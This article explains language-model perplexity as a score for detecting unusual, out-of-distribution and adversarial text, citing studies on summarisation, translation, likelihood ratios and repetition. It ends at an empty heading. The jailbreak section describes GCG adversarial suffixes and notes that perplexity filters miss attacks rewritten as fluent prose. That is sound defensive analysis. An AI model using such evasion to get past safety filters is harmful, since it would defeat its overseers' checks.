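# Language model perplexity as a score for anomalous and adversarial text

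## What perplexity measures and how it becomes a detector

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The harder the text is for the model to predict, the higher its perplexity. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, trace the term to the speech recognition work of Fred Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM. Researchers usually use perplexity to compare models, running several over the same text and preferring the one with the lowest score. To use it as a detector, they keep the model fixed, score different texts, and flag those with unusually high perplexity. Researchers have used this method to detect documents unlike the model's training data and the gibberish that automated attacks attach to harmful requests.

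### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "blue" and "clear" should get a fair share of the probability and "refrigerator" almost none. Because any word can be broken into known fragments, or single letters if necessary, a model can assign a probability to any string, including strings that no person would write.

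The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Multiplying hundreds of numbers below one soon gives a result too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.05 has 3.00.

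Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It measures how uncertain the prediction is before the next token is known, while surprisal measures how improbable the actual token was. If eight tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08 nats.

To get the perplexity of a text x with t tokens, average the surprisals of the tokens that actually occur and take the exponential:

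PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | all tokens before xᵢ) )

Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.25. The surprisals are 1.61, 2.30, 0.69, 3.00 and 1.39 nats, which add up to 8.99. Their mean is about 1.80, and the exponential of the mean, about 6.03, is the perplexity. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result, since their product is 0.000125, its inverse is 8,000, and the fifth root of 8,000 is 6.03. The base of the logarithm does not matter as long as the exponential uses the same base.

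The exponential converts an average in nats into an equivalent number of equally likely choices. A perplexity of 6.03 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among six equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a toy language with three words, red, blue and green. If a model gives each word a probability of one third, every sequence has a perplexity of exactly 3. If the model instead gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the sequence "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, which is also the exponential of that model's entropy. Under the same model, a sequence of five reds has a perplexity of 1.25.

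Because the score is an average, a single token affects it more in a short text than in a long one. Replacing the 0.5 token in the five-token text above with a token of probability 0.0001 raises the perplexity from 6.03 to about 33. The same single replacement in a hundred-token text with the same starting perplexity raises it only to about 6.6. One rare word can therefore give a very short prompt a high score, and a long stretch of ordinary prose can hide a strange passage, which is why some filters score a text in short windows.

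### Why perplexities from different models do not compare

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model that scores it. Jurafsky and Martin report results for three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on the same 1.5 million words from that newspaper. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, the one that also used the preceding word had 170, and the one that used the two preceding words had 109. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* reports perplexities for 18 large models on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, ranging from 2.8 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 13.9 (Qwen 2.5 0.5B). A filter that flags text with a perplexity above 10 would flag WikiText-2 if it used the Qwen model and pass it if it used the Llama model.

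Some of that spread reflects how well each model predicts English, and some comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Perplexity is based on the average surprisal per token, so a tokenizer that cuts the same text more finely spreads the total surprisal over more tokens and lowers the perplexity. Mixtral's tokenizer cuts WikiText-2 into 328,704 tokens, 13.8 percent more than Llama 3's 288,768. Taylor and McCoy corrected for this by dividing each model's total surprisal by Llama's token count, which is equivalent to raising the perplexity to the power of the ratio of the model's token count to Llama's. This raised Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity by 21.6 percent, from 4.10 to 4.99. Mixtral 8x7B ranked ahead of Gemma 3 27B before the correction, 4.10 against 4.74, and behind it afterward, 4.99 against 4.90.

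An untrained model shows perplexity's dependence on the tokenizer more clearly. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) consider an untrained model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Its surprisal at every step is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so its perplexity equals the vocabulary size. A model with 1,000 tokens would therefore look better than one with 50,000, with a perplexity fifty times lower, though neither has learned anything. The common remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this measure, bits-per-byte, still scores untrained models differently depending on their vocabulary size. On English web text, untrained models with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens score best, and the best-scoring size is different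 for Hindi, French, Russian or code.

The scoring procedure affects perplexity even when the model, tokenizer and text stay the same. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example using the large version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 can take in at most 1,024 tokens at once. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 is 19.44 with separate 1,024-token blocks, but 16.44 if the blocks overlap by half, so that each token after the first block has at least 512 tokens of context.

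A threshold is valid only for the model, tokenizer and procedure used to set it. A cut-off of 400 under GPT-2 does not indicate what the cut-off should be under Llama. Researchers can sensibly compare studies by the share of attacks that a filter catches and the share of harmless text that it flags, but both depend on which texts each study used.

### Building a detector

Most work on detecting hostile prompts concerns models that refuse many harmful requests because of safety training. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to answer anyway. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a harmful request to jailbreak the model. Researchers first tested most perplexity filters on the gibberish-like suffixes produced by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

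A perplexity filter needs a reference model, whose probabilities produce the score and which can be the protected model or a different one. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored every prompt with GPT-2. They suspect that it works well because it was trained mostly on web pages that people had filtered for quality, which gave it something like a human sense of what text looks like. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used each protected model as its own reference. This takes little extra computation because a model computes the probabilities of its input anyway, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's Gemini models, notes that a careful implementation might add none.

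After choosing a reference model, the engineer collects harmless text like the text the system will receive, scores it, and sets a threshold that only a small share exceeds. If 5 percent of the harmless sample scores above the threshold, about 5 percent of future harmless prompts should too, provided they resemble the sample. The filter then flags every text that scores above the threshold, and the system may refuse to answer it, pass it to a check that uses more computation, or send it to a person. Some filters skip the exponential and compare the mean surprisal with the threshold, which changes the scale of the scores but not the order of the texts.

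Researchers also set thresholds in other ways, and the choice affects the results. Jain and colleagues used the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, without any attack text added. None of those requests trips the filter, but prompts from ordinary users may still do so. Alon and Kamfonas tuned their cut-offs on a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts. This fits the attacks in the mixture better, but there is no particular reason to expect the same fit for other kinds of attack.

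### Measuring a detector

The usual measures of detector performance are calculated from the number of harmless and hostile texts on each side of the threshold. The counts below are invented and assume 900 harmless prompts, 100 attacks and a threshold at a perplexity of 300.

| Perplexity | Harmless prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 720 | 10 |
| 100 to 300 | 135 | 10 |
| Above 300 (flagged) | 45 | 80 |
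| Total | 900 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags, 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, 80 of 125, or 64 percent.

F1 and F2 combine precision P and recall R into one score, (1 + β²)·P·R / (β²·P + R), with β = 1 for F1 and β = 2 for F2. F1 weights precision and recall equally and is 0.71 here. F2 gives more weight to recall and is 0.76. Alon and Kamfonas chose F2 because they considered missing an attack worse than refusing a harmless prompt. That is a policy judgement, and a service with many impatient customers might decide differently.

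AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn attack scores above a randomly drawn harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a pair from the same row of the table counts as half, this probability is 97.5 percent for an attack in the top row, 87.5 percent for one in the middle row and 40 percent for one in the bottom row. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by the number of attacks in each row, gives an AUROC of 0.91.

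That good result doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If the same filter, with the same 5 percent false positive rate and 80 percent recall, handles 10,000 prompts of which 100 are attacks, it flags 495 harmless prompts and 80 attacks. Precision falls from 64 percent to 14 percent and F2 from 0.76 to 0.41, while AUROC does not change. Attacks made up less than 1 percent of the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas assembled, and their share of real traffic may well be lower. For a filter on a public service, the false positive rate is probably the first figure to check.

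Studies of jailbreaks also report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate does not correspond exactly to recall. Alon and Kamfonas count a prompt as an attack if it was intended as one, whether or not it would have worked on any particular model, so a filter can lose recall in their test by missing a prompt that the protected model would have refused anyway.

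### What the method takes for granted

Every filter of this kind relies on the assumption that the text it should catch is unusual and that the model gives unusual text a low probability. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in computer logs (the records that machines keep of their own activity), states this assumption explicitly. Entries that an attack causes should differ from normal ones in vocabulary, syntax and order, so a model trained on normal logs should give them a low probability. That model is trained on the same kind of text that counts as normal for its task. A prompt filter built on GPT-2 has a looser standard, because GPT-2's probabilities reflect what is normal in the web pages it was trained on. Program code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity for that reason alone, as the Gemini paper warns, and a filter will flag them even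 when there is no attack.

The assumption can also fail when unusual text scores as likely and so passes the filter. In the toy language above, a long run of nothing but "red" is the most probable sequence of its length and has a perplexity of 1.25. A sample from that model would almost never look like this, because nearly all long samples fall in the typical set, where the perplexity is close to 1.89. A threshold that flags only high perplexity would miss the run of "red". Training data can have a similar effect, since a model gives an artificially high probability to a passage it saw in training, however odd the passage is.

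Harmful text need not be unusual, since a dangerous question can be written in ordinary English. The Gemini paper therefore predicts that perplexity filters will work only against attacks whose text people cannot make sense of. In the invented table, if the attackers rewrote all 100 of their prompts as ordinary prose and every one landed in the lowest row, recall would drop to zero. AUROC would drop to 0.40, which is worse than chance, because a fifth of the harmless prompts would now score higher than any attack. Lowering the threshold to 100 would flag 180 harmless prompts and no attacks.

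## Flagging documents unlike the training data in summarisation and translation

A summarisation model trained on BBC news will also summarise a chat log, and the result may look as confident as its other summaries. Its operator would like a warning when an input is out-of-distribution, meaning that its source or subject is unlike the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested perplexity for this purpose on a summarisation model and a translation model. They concluded that it was a poor choice, although it is an obvious candidate and takes little compute.

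Their study uses the perplexity of the output, where each token's probability is conditional on the whole input and the output tokens before it. A high score means that the model's own summary or translation was improbable given the input. The score does not directly measure how odd the input is.

### How the perplexities overlapped

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries, and then ran it on five other collections. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom also contain news, while Reddit TIFU (personal stories from a Reddit forum), ForumSum and SAMSum contain informal writing or dialogue. Shared vocabulary supports this division. The overlap in distinct words with the XSum training data is 32.4 percent for XSum's own test articles, 31.1 percent for CNN/Daily Mail and 10.4 percent for SAMSum.

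Perplexity did fairly well on the informal collections, with an AUROC of 0.91 for Reddit TIFU, 0.85 for SAMSum and 0.80 for ForumSum. It did worse on Newsroom, at 0.67, and fell below chance on CNN/Daily Mail, at 0.42. A randomly chosen CNN/Daily Mail article was therefore more likely than not to score lower than a randomly chosen BBC article, even though the model had trained only on BBC articles.

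The translation results were worse. Ren and colleagues trained an English-to-French model on data from a 2015 translation competition, WMT15, and tested it on nine other datasets. The highest AUROC was 0.66, for passages from the Koran. The law, medicine, information technology and film subtitle sets all scored below 0.4. A filter that flagged high perplexity would have passed most of the texts in those four sets and flagged a larger share of texts like the training data.

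Ren and colleagues do not explain the low CNN/Daily Mail scores, but copying is a likely cause. When a summary repeats a sentence from the article, each next word is easy to predict because it is already in the input. *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (2020) found that low-entropy predictions on CNN/Daily Mail were largely those that reproduced word pairs from the article. It also found that the human-written summaries in CNN/Daily Mail copy far more than those in XSum. The models making those predictions had been trained on CNN/Daily Mail, so the finding may apply only partly to a model trained on XSum. Still, one example that Ren and colleagues print, about a Scottish football manager, is a sentence copied word for word from the article. It is among the three CNN/Daily Mail summaries with the lowest combined rank for perplexity and embedding distance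 (a measure explained below), so its perplexity must have been low.

Stock phrases may also have contributed. For some CNN/Daily Mail articles, including one about a potato crisp shaped like a skull, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". The model presumably memorised this phrase from the BBC pages in its training data, and a memorised phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. Ren and colleagues call this a common failure but don't report perplexity separately for these summaries, so how much they contributed to the effect is unknown.

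### Measuring distance between embeddings

Ren and colleagues proposed scores based on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally. They computed an input embedding by averaging the final-layer vectors of the encoder, which processes the input, over all input tokens. They computed an output embedding in the same way from the decoder, which generates the output. If the embedding of a new text lies far from those of the training texts, it is probably unlike the training data.

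To measure "far", they fitted a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the embeddings of 10,000 XSum training examples. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding z is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training embeddings vary little. A second score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to another Gaussian, fitted to 10,000 documents from a general web crawl. It is positive when a text lies closer to the web documents than to the training domain. A third score comes from a simple classifier trained to tell the XSum embeddings from the web embeddings.

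The AUROCs below are for scores computed on the summaries.

| Collection | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.989 |
| Newsroom | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 | 0.982 |
| Reddit TIFU | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| ForumSum | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| SAMSum | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The relative distance and the classifier had an advantage over perplexity because they drew on a sample of web text. The plain distance used only XSum and still reached 0.944 on CNN/Daily Mail, so the extra data explains little of the gap. Random noise in the perplexity estimate also explains little of it. Averaging perplexity over ten runs, with random parts of the network switched off in each, takes ten times as much computation and raised perplexity's CNN/Daily Mail figure only to 0.497.

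In translation, the relative distance of the input had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97 on eight of the nine sets, and 0.39 on the ninth, law. No method flagged the legal text, perhaps because it shares more of its distinct words with the training sample (48.8 percent) than held-out text from the training domain does (45.4 percent). Missing it would have done little harm, because the model's translations of legal text scored higher on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, than its translations of any other set, including the held-out text.

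### What perplexity still predicted

An operator often cares more about whether an output is good than about where the input came from. Ren and colleagues therefore paid raters to grade 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of summaries that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0 means no relation, and 1 means identical rankings.

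On XSum, whose articles were familiar to the model, perplexity correlated better with the human ratings (τ = 0.256) than the relative distance of the output did (τ = 0.053). The correlation for perplexity was weaker on unfamiliar text, at 0.186 on CNN/Daily Mail, 0.081 on Reddit TIFU and 0.068 on SAMSum. With 100 summaries per collection, the standard error is roughly 0.07, so the last two figures are hardly distinguishable from zero.

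Over all four collections together, perplexity reached 0.300 and the relative distance 0.385. Adding the percentile ranks of the two scores raised this to 0.415. The combination did not help on XSum, where it reached 0.250. Perplexity weakened less in translation. Its τ with BLEURT was 0.309 on familiar text, 0.286 over all sets, and above 0.22 on each unfamiliar set. The combination again did better over all sets, at 0.361.

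A system can use the combined score to decide which outputs to withhold. As Ren and colleagues raised the share of withheld summaries, the system withheld those of Reddit stories and dialogues first. It kept almost all the CNN/Daily Mail summaries until it was withholding about 30 percent of the total. That seems sensible, since raters gave the CNN/Daily Mail summaries an average quality of 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for XSum and 0.38 for SAMSum.

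### Why foreign text can score as likely

Perplexity mixes two quantities, which a standard identity separates. Let q be the source of a text and p the model that scores it. The average surprisal per token is then

average surprisal = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the entropy of the source, the surprisal that would remain even if the model matched the source exactly. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal due to the difference between the model and the source. It is never negative and is zero when they match. Detecting text unlike the training data requires the KL term, but perplexity reflects only the sum of the two.

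Suppose that familiar news has an entropy of 2.5 nats per token and the model's mismatch with it adds 0.1. The total is 2.6 nats, a perplexity of 13.5. If formulaic notices from an unfamiliar source have an entropy of 1.2 and a mismatch of 0.8, their total is 2.0 nats, a perplexity of 7.4. The mismatch is eight times as large for the notices, but any perplexity threshold low enough to flag them would also flag the news.

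The translation model's perplexity on its own output may be low even when the input is strange and the translation is bad. The model used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial translations at each step and so favours output with low perplexity.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) had already reported such a failure in image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* Models trained on everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers (SVHN) than to the kind of photographs they were trained on.

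### Cancelling the shared part with a second model

Some documents have high perplexity for reasons other than being unlike the training data, and a likelihood ratio partly corrects for this. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed the method for bacterial DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Biologists keep discovering new bacteria, and a classifier trained on ten classes will assign a fragment from an eleventh to one of the ten. A model trained on DNA from the known classes should give such a fragment a low probability. In practice, the probability depended heavily on the fragment's proportion of the letters G and C, which unrelated bacteria can share.

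The derivation treats each sequence x as a background part, x_B, which follows such broad statistics, and a semantic part, x_S, which contains the patterns specific to the familiar data. If the two parts are independent, the log-probability under the main model p is a sum:

ln p(x) = ln p(x_B) + ln p(x_S)

A second model, p₀, trains on the same data after random changes have destroyed most of the specific patterns but left the broad statistics in place. The log-likelihood ratio is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

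LLR(x) = [ln p(x_B) − ln p₀(x_B)] + [ln p(x_S) − ln p₀(x_S)]

If both models have learned the background equally well, the first bracket is close to zero. This leaves the second, which should be large for familiar sequences because only the main model has learned their patterns. A detector flags sequences with a low ratio. The subtraction covers the whole sequence, so nobody has to decide which positions are background.

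In an invented example from a weather assistant, the main model was trained on weather requests and the background model on the same requests with many words randomly replaced. The first request below resembles the weather requests but contains two rare words, and the second does not resemble them but is made of common words.

| Request | Main model's token probabilities | Background model's token probabilities |
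|---|---|---|
| will it sleet in Tulsa | 0.1, 0.5, 0.01, 0.5, 0.002 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.0005, 0.5, 0.0001 |
| is it the best one | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02, 0.1 |

Under the main model, the familiar request has a perplexity of 18.2 and the foreign one 11.5, so a perplexity filter would wrongly flag the familiar request first. In the ratio, "will", "it" and "in" cancel because both models give them the same probability. "Sleet" and "Tulsa" are each 20 times as probable under the main model, which gives a ratio of 400 and an LLR of 5.99. For the foreign request, only "one" has a different probability under the two models. The ratio is 0.5 and the LLR is −0.69, so the detector now ranks the two requests correctly.

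For the DNA test, Ren and colleagues trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 classes discovered after 2016, in fragments of 250 letters. They trained the background model on fragments with letters replaced at random and penalised large weights in the network. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626, and the likelihood ratio had 0.755. At a threshold that caught 80 percent of the foreign fragments, the ratio reduced the false positive rate from 66 to 47 percent. It beat every alternative they tried, but a false positive rate of 47 percent is still far from reliable. The method also needs some foreign data, real or simulated, to choose how much noise to add.

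### Likelihood ratios on text

Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, used the ratio to detect requests outside the functions of assistants that set alarms or report the weather. Annotators saw the existing types of request and wrote sensible English sentences that fitted none of them, such as "how much did I spend yesterday". About 4,590 sentences remained after other annotators checked them. The main model was a small language model trained on ordinary requests. The background model was trained on the same requests with half the words replaced at random. The replacements were drawn from the vocabulary with equal probability, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to the square root of word frequency.

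Gangal and colleagues write that ratios always outperformed plain likelihood, but their AUROCs do not fully support this. On the new sentences, plain likelihood reached 0.954. The ratio with square-root noise raised this to 0.964, while those with equal-probability and plain-frequency noise lowered it to 0.947 and 0.936. All three ratios did improve F1. On SNIPS, an existing collection whose foreign sentences are request types held out of training, the ratios raised AUROC much more, from 0.817 to between 0.900 and 0.940. How much a ratio helps depends on the noise used to produce its background model, and the best noise differed between the two collections.

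A large pretrained model can serve as the background model, with no need for artificial noise. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divided a text's probability under the base model by its probability under the same model after fine-tuning (further training) on the familiar domain. A high ratio indicates text from outside that domain. A company that has fine-tuned an open model on its own documents already has both models. The base model approximates human language in general, which is a better guess at what unfamiliar documents look like than random strings of words.

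With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.994 on Gangal and colleagues' sentences, and from 0.912 to 0.993 on Zhang and colleagues' own split of SNIPS. On CLINC150, which has 150 familiar request types, it raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917. A method that used the labels of those types reached 0.982, so labels still help when there are many request types. An earlier study using GPT-2 found that the ratio performed worse than another method, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the different result to the size of the models.

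Their most dramatic comparison is weak evidence about perplexity. With posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as the familiar text and single sentences from film reviews as the foreign text, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 and the ratio 1.000. Plain likelihood is the probability of the whole text, which shrinks with every token, and the newsgroup posts are much longer than the review sentences. A 10-token sentence with 3 nats per token has a total surprisal of 30 nats, while a 200-token post with 2 nats per token has 400, so the post looks more foreign although its perplexity is lower. Perplexity removes this effect because it averages surprisal over tokens. Zhang and colleagues also define the plain score using the base model, which had no special training on the newsgroup posts.

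Embedding distance did as well as the ratio on this test. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, used distances in the embeddings of a pretrained model without fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues quote their AUROC against the review sentences as 1.000. When unfamiliar text differs this much from the familiar text, the choice between the two methods probably matters little.

Short questions are harder to flag. Zhang and colleagues tried to use a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics to separate mathematics problems from general yes-or-no questions. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13. Having the model answer each question and scoring the answer raised the AUROC to 0.61, since the model tended to answer the general questions with needless calculations or repeated sentences. The same change raised a legal model's AUROC from 0.39 to 0.89.

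### Changes of style and changes of subject

Whether perplexity works also depends on how the unfamiliar text differs from the training data. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish background shift from semantic shift. Both are defined for a classifier that labels texts, such as one that marks reviews "positive" or "negative". In a background shift, the features that change are unrelated to the label, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews. In a semantic shift, the features that change determine the label, usually because a new class appears, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

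They compared perplexity with classifier confidence, the probability that a classifier gives to its preferred label. For perplexity, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the familiar texts and scored the inputs themselves. For confidence, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of similar size, to predict the labels. In theory, confidence should not react to background shift. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label y is

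p(y | x) ∝ p(x_B) · p(x_S | y) · p(y)

and p(x_B), being the same for every label, cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Perplexity responds to both parts. That helps when the background changes but can bury a change in a few decisive words under the surprisal of everything else.

Of the 14 pairs of datasets they tested, 12 had mainly background shift and two had semantic shift. Perplexity won 11 of the 12 and lost both of the others. These five pairs include its losses:

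| Familiar text | Foreign text | Shift | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Sentence pairs, several genres (MNLI) | Sentence pairs, another source (RTE) | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| Five news categories | 36 other news categories | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
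| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other Wikipedia categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Two pairs are weak evidence for the semantic half of the finding, but other results agree with it. Confidence became a better detector as Arora and colleagues moved more news categories from the familiar side to the foreign side. Gangal and colleagues found that confidence beat plain likelihood by 0.935 to 0.817 on SNIPS, where the foreign requests belong to unseen classes.

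Detecting a background shift is not always useful. The review classifier was 93.8 percent accurate on the film sentences and 94.4 percent on the Yelp reviews. A perplexity filter with an AUROC of 0.987 would reliably reject the Yelp reviews, even though the classifier was just as accurate on them. Perplexity also failed to detect small changes, such as a spelling error in one word (AUROC 0.439), and repetitive text, because repetition can lower perplexity.

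The 2022 summarisation study found against perplexity, but it scored only the summaries a model wrote, not the articles. Arora and colleagues scored the unfamiliar text itself, using a model tuned to the familiar text. Perplexity measured that way might separate BBC from CNN articles, which differ mainly in background.

### Likelihood scores in recent benchmarks

Recent benchmarks of text anomaly detection, the wider task of finding spam, offensive posts and other unusual text, have focused on embeddings. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Text-ADBench* (Xiao, 2025) both combine embeddings from language models with anomaly detection algorithms. *SIM* (2026), which introduces a method for locating the anomalous words within a text, compares it with seven embedding-based detectors and a commercial language model, but not with a likelihood score.

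The latest broad comparison that includes a likelihood score appears to be the spam test in a 2025 conference paper by Zhang and colleagues. The test uses a 2023 benchmark of email and text messages. The first two scores below use no spam in training, and the last two do. All figures are AUROCs, and the likelihoods and ratios come from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Messages | Plain likelihood | Ratio, no spam seen | Ratio, spam seen | RoBERTa classifier, spam seen |
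|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| SpamAssassin email | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Enron email | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

With examples of spam, the ratio matches a dedicated classifier. Without them, its performance depends on what the spam looks like. It does far better than plain likelihood on the Enron emails but worse on SMS. At a threshold that catches 95 percent of SMS spam, plain likelihood flags 9 percent of legitimate messages and the ratio flags 49 percent.

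Zhang and colleagues attribute the SMS result to the deliberate misspellings that spammers use to get past filters. The ratio relies on text unlike the training data still being natural language, which the base model can predict well. Both models give a message full of misspellings a low probability, so dividing one probability by the other cancels much of the evidence. GCG's gibberish suffixes are not natural language either, so plain perplexity is probably a better score for them.

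## Repeated and simple text that scores as highly likely

Gibberish has high perplexity because the preceding text doesn't help the model predict the next token. Repetition lowers perplexity because once a phrase has occurred, a language model gives a high probability to its occurring again. A message that repeats one phrase fifty times can therefore score as more likely than a well-written paragraph. Some text that doesn't repeat itself, such as a count from 1 to 100, also has low perplexity because it is very simple or very common. A filter that flags only high perplexity passes all such text, even when a person would find it strange.

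### How much repetition lowers perplexity

Researchers who build text generators sometimes use perplexity to grade the output, treating a lower score as a sign of more fluent writing. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested this practice in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (a PLM is a pretrained language model). They used the large version of GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from WikiText-2, which is drawn from articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated highly. They then damaged each passage by repeating its last one, five or ten tokens up to twelve times, as a faulty generator might.

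| Tokens repeated | Extra copies | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412.0 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 87.8 | 24.6% |
| Last 1 | 12 | 34.9 | 0.4% |
| Last 5 | 1 | 50.2 | 39.2% |
| Last 5 | 12 | 8.4 | 0.0% |
| Last 10 | 1 | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0.0% |

A sensible measure of quality would have risen in every row. The last column is better evidence than the means, because a few passages with enormous perplexities dominate the original mean (the standard deviation is 3,546). In the second row, the mean fell by almost half although most passages scored higher. Most of them presumably already end in a full stop, which makes a second one unlikely. By the third extra copy, the model predicts the repetition, and only a quarter of the passages still score above their original perplexity.

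Wang and colleagues also repeated entire passages two, three and four times. Perplexity again fell significantly, though they show this only as a plot.

Part of the fall comes from length, as the paper acknowledges. Later tokens have more context, so longer texts tend to score lower even without repetition. One of the paper's passages has two sentences about the emperor Nero, which score 77.3 and 187.9 separately and 60.6 together. But length can't explain a mean of 4.8, because the same model scores ordinary WikiText-2 prose at about 16 even with hundreds of tokens of context, and the damaged passages averaged only 196 tokens.

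### Other cases of low-scoring junk

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tried to recover passages that GPT-2 had memorised from its training data. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each with the largest GPT-2 model and read those with the lowest perplexity, because they expected the model to give memorised text an unusually high probability. Some of these samples were memorised, including the whole of a common software licence, but many were junk. Most of the low-perplexity samples that were not memorised repeated one string over and over, such as "I love you". Others were trivial, such as the count from 1 to 100.

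The effect appears even in very short strings. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) scored 50-character snippets with Pythia-70M, a small open model. Among snippets that people had written, the two with the lowest perplexity consisted of repeated underscores. The next lowest were the openings of links to well-known websites and the printer's placeholder "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". The Gemini paper warns that web addresses can have high perplexity, but this applies to random identifiers later in the address, since a familiar opening is easy to predict.

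Perplexity was also a poor measure of coherence in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024). Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues altered the internal state of several models to push their output towards a topic such as yoga. When they pushed too hard, the models repeated themselves, in one case writing the word "initially" again and again. They measured the damage with perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B and with coherence ratings from the same model, which agreed well with human ratings. The perplexity scores did not agree with the coherence ratings. The researchers suspect that repetition was the cause, since a token that has already appeared twenty times in a row is easy to predict and so lowers perplexity. They therefore gave the perplexity results little importance.

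A low perplexity score doesn't show which kind of predictable text a passage is. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, had a larger Pythia model continue Wikipedia passages on four technical subjects. They collected every stretch of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41 percent of these stretches occurred in the training data, and 21 percent repeated part of the prompt. For genetics, lowering the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the number of stretches from 1,337 to 8,787 and made the output more repetitive.

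### Why models expect repetition

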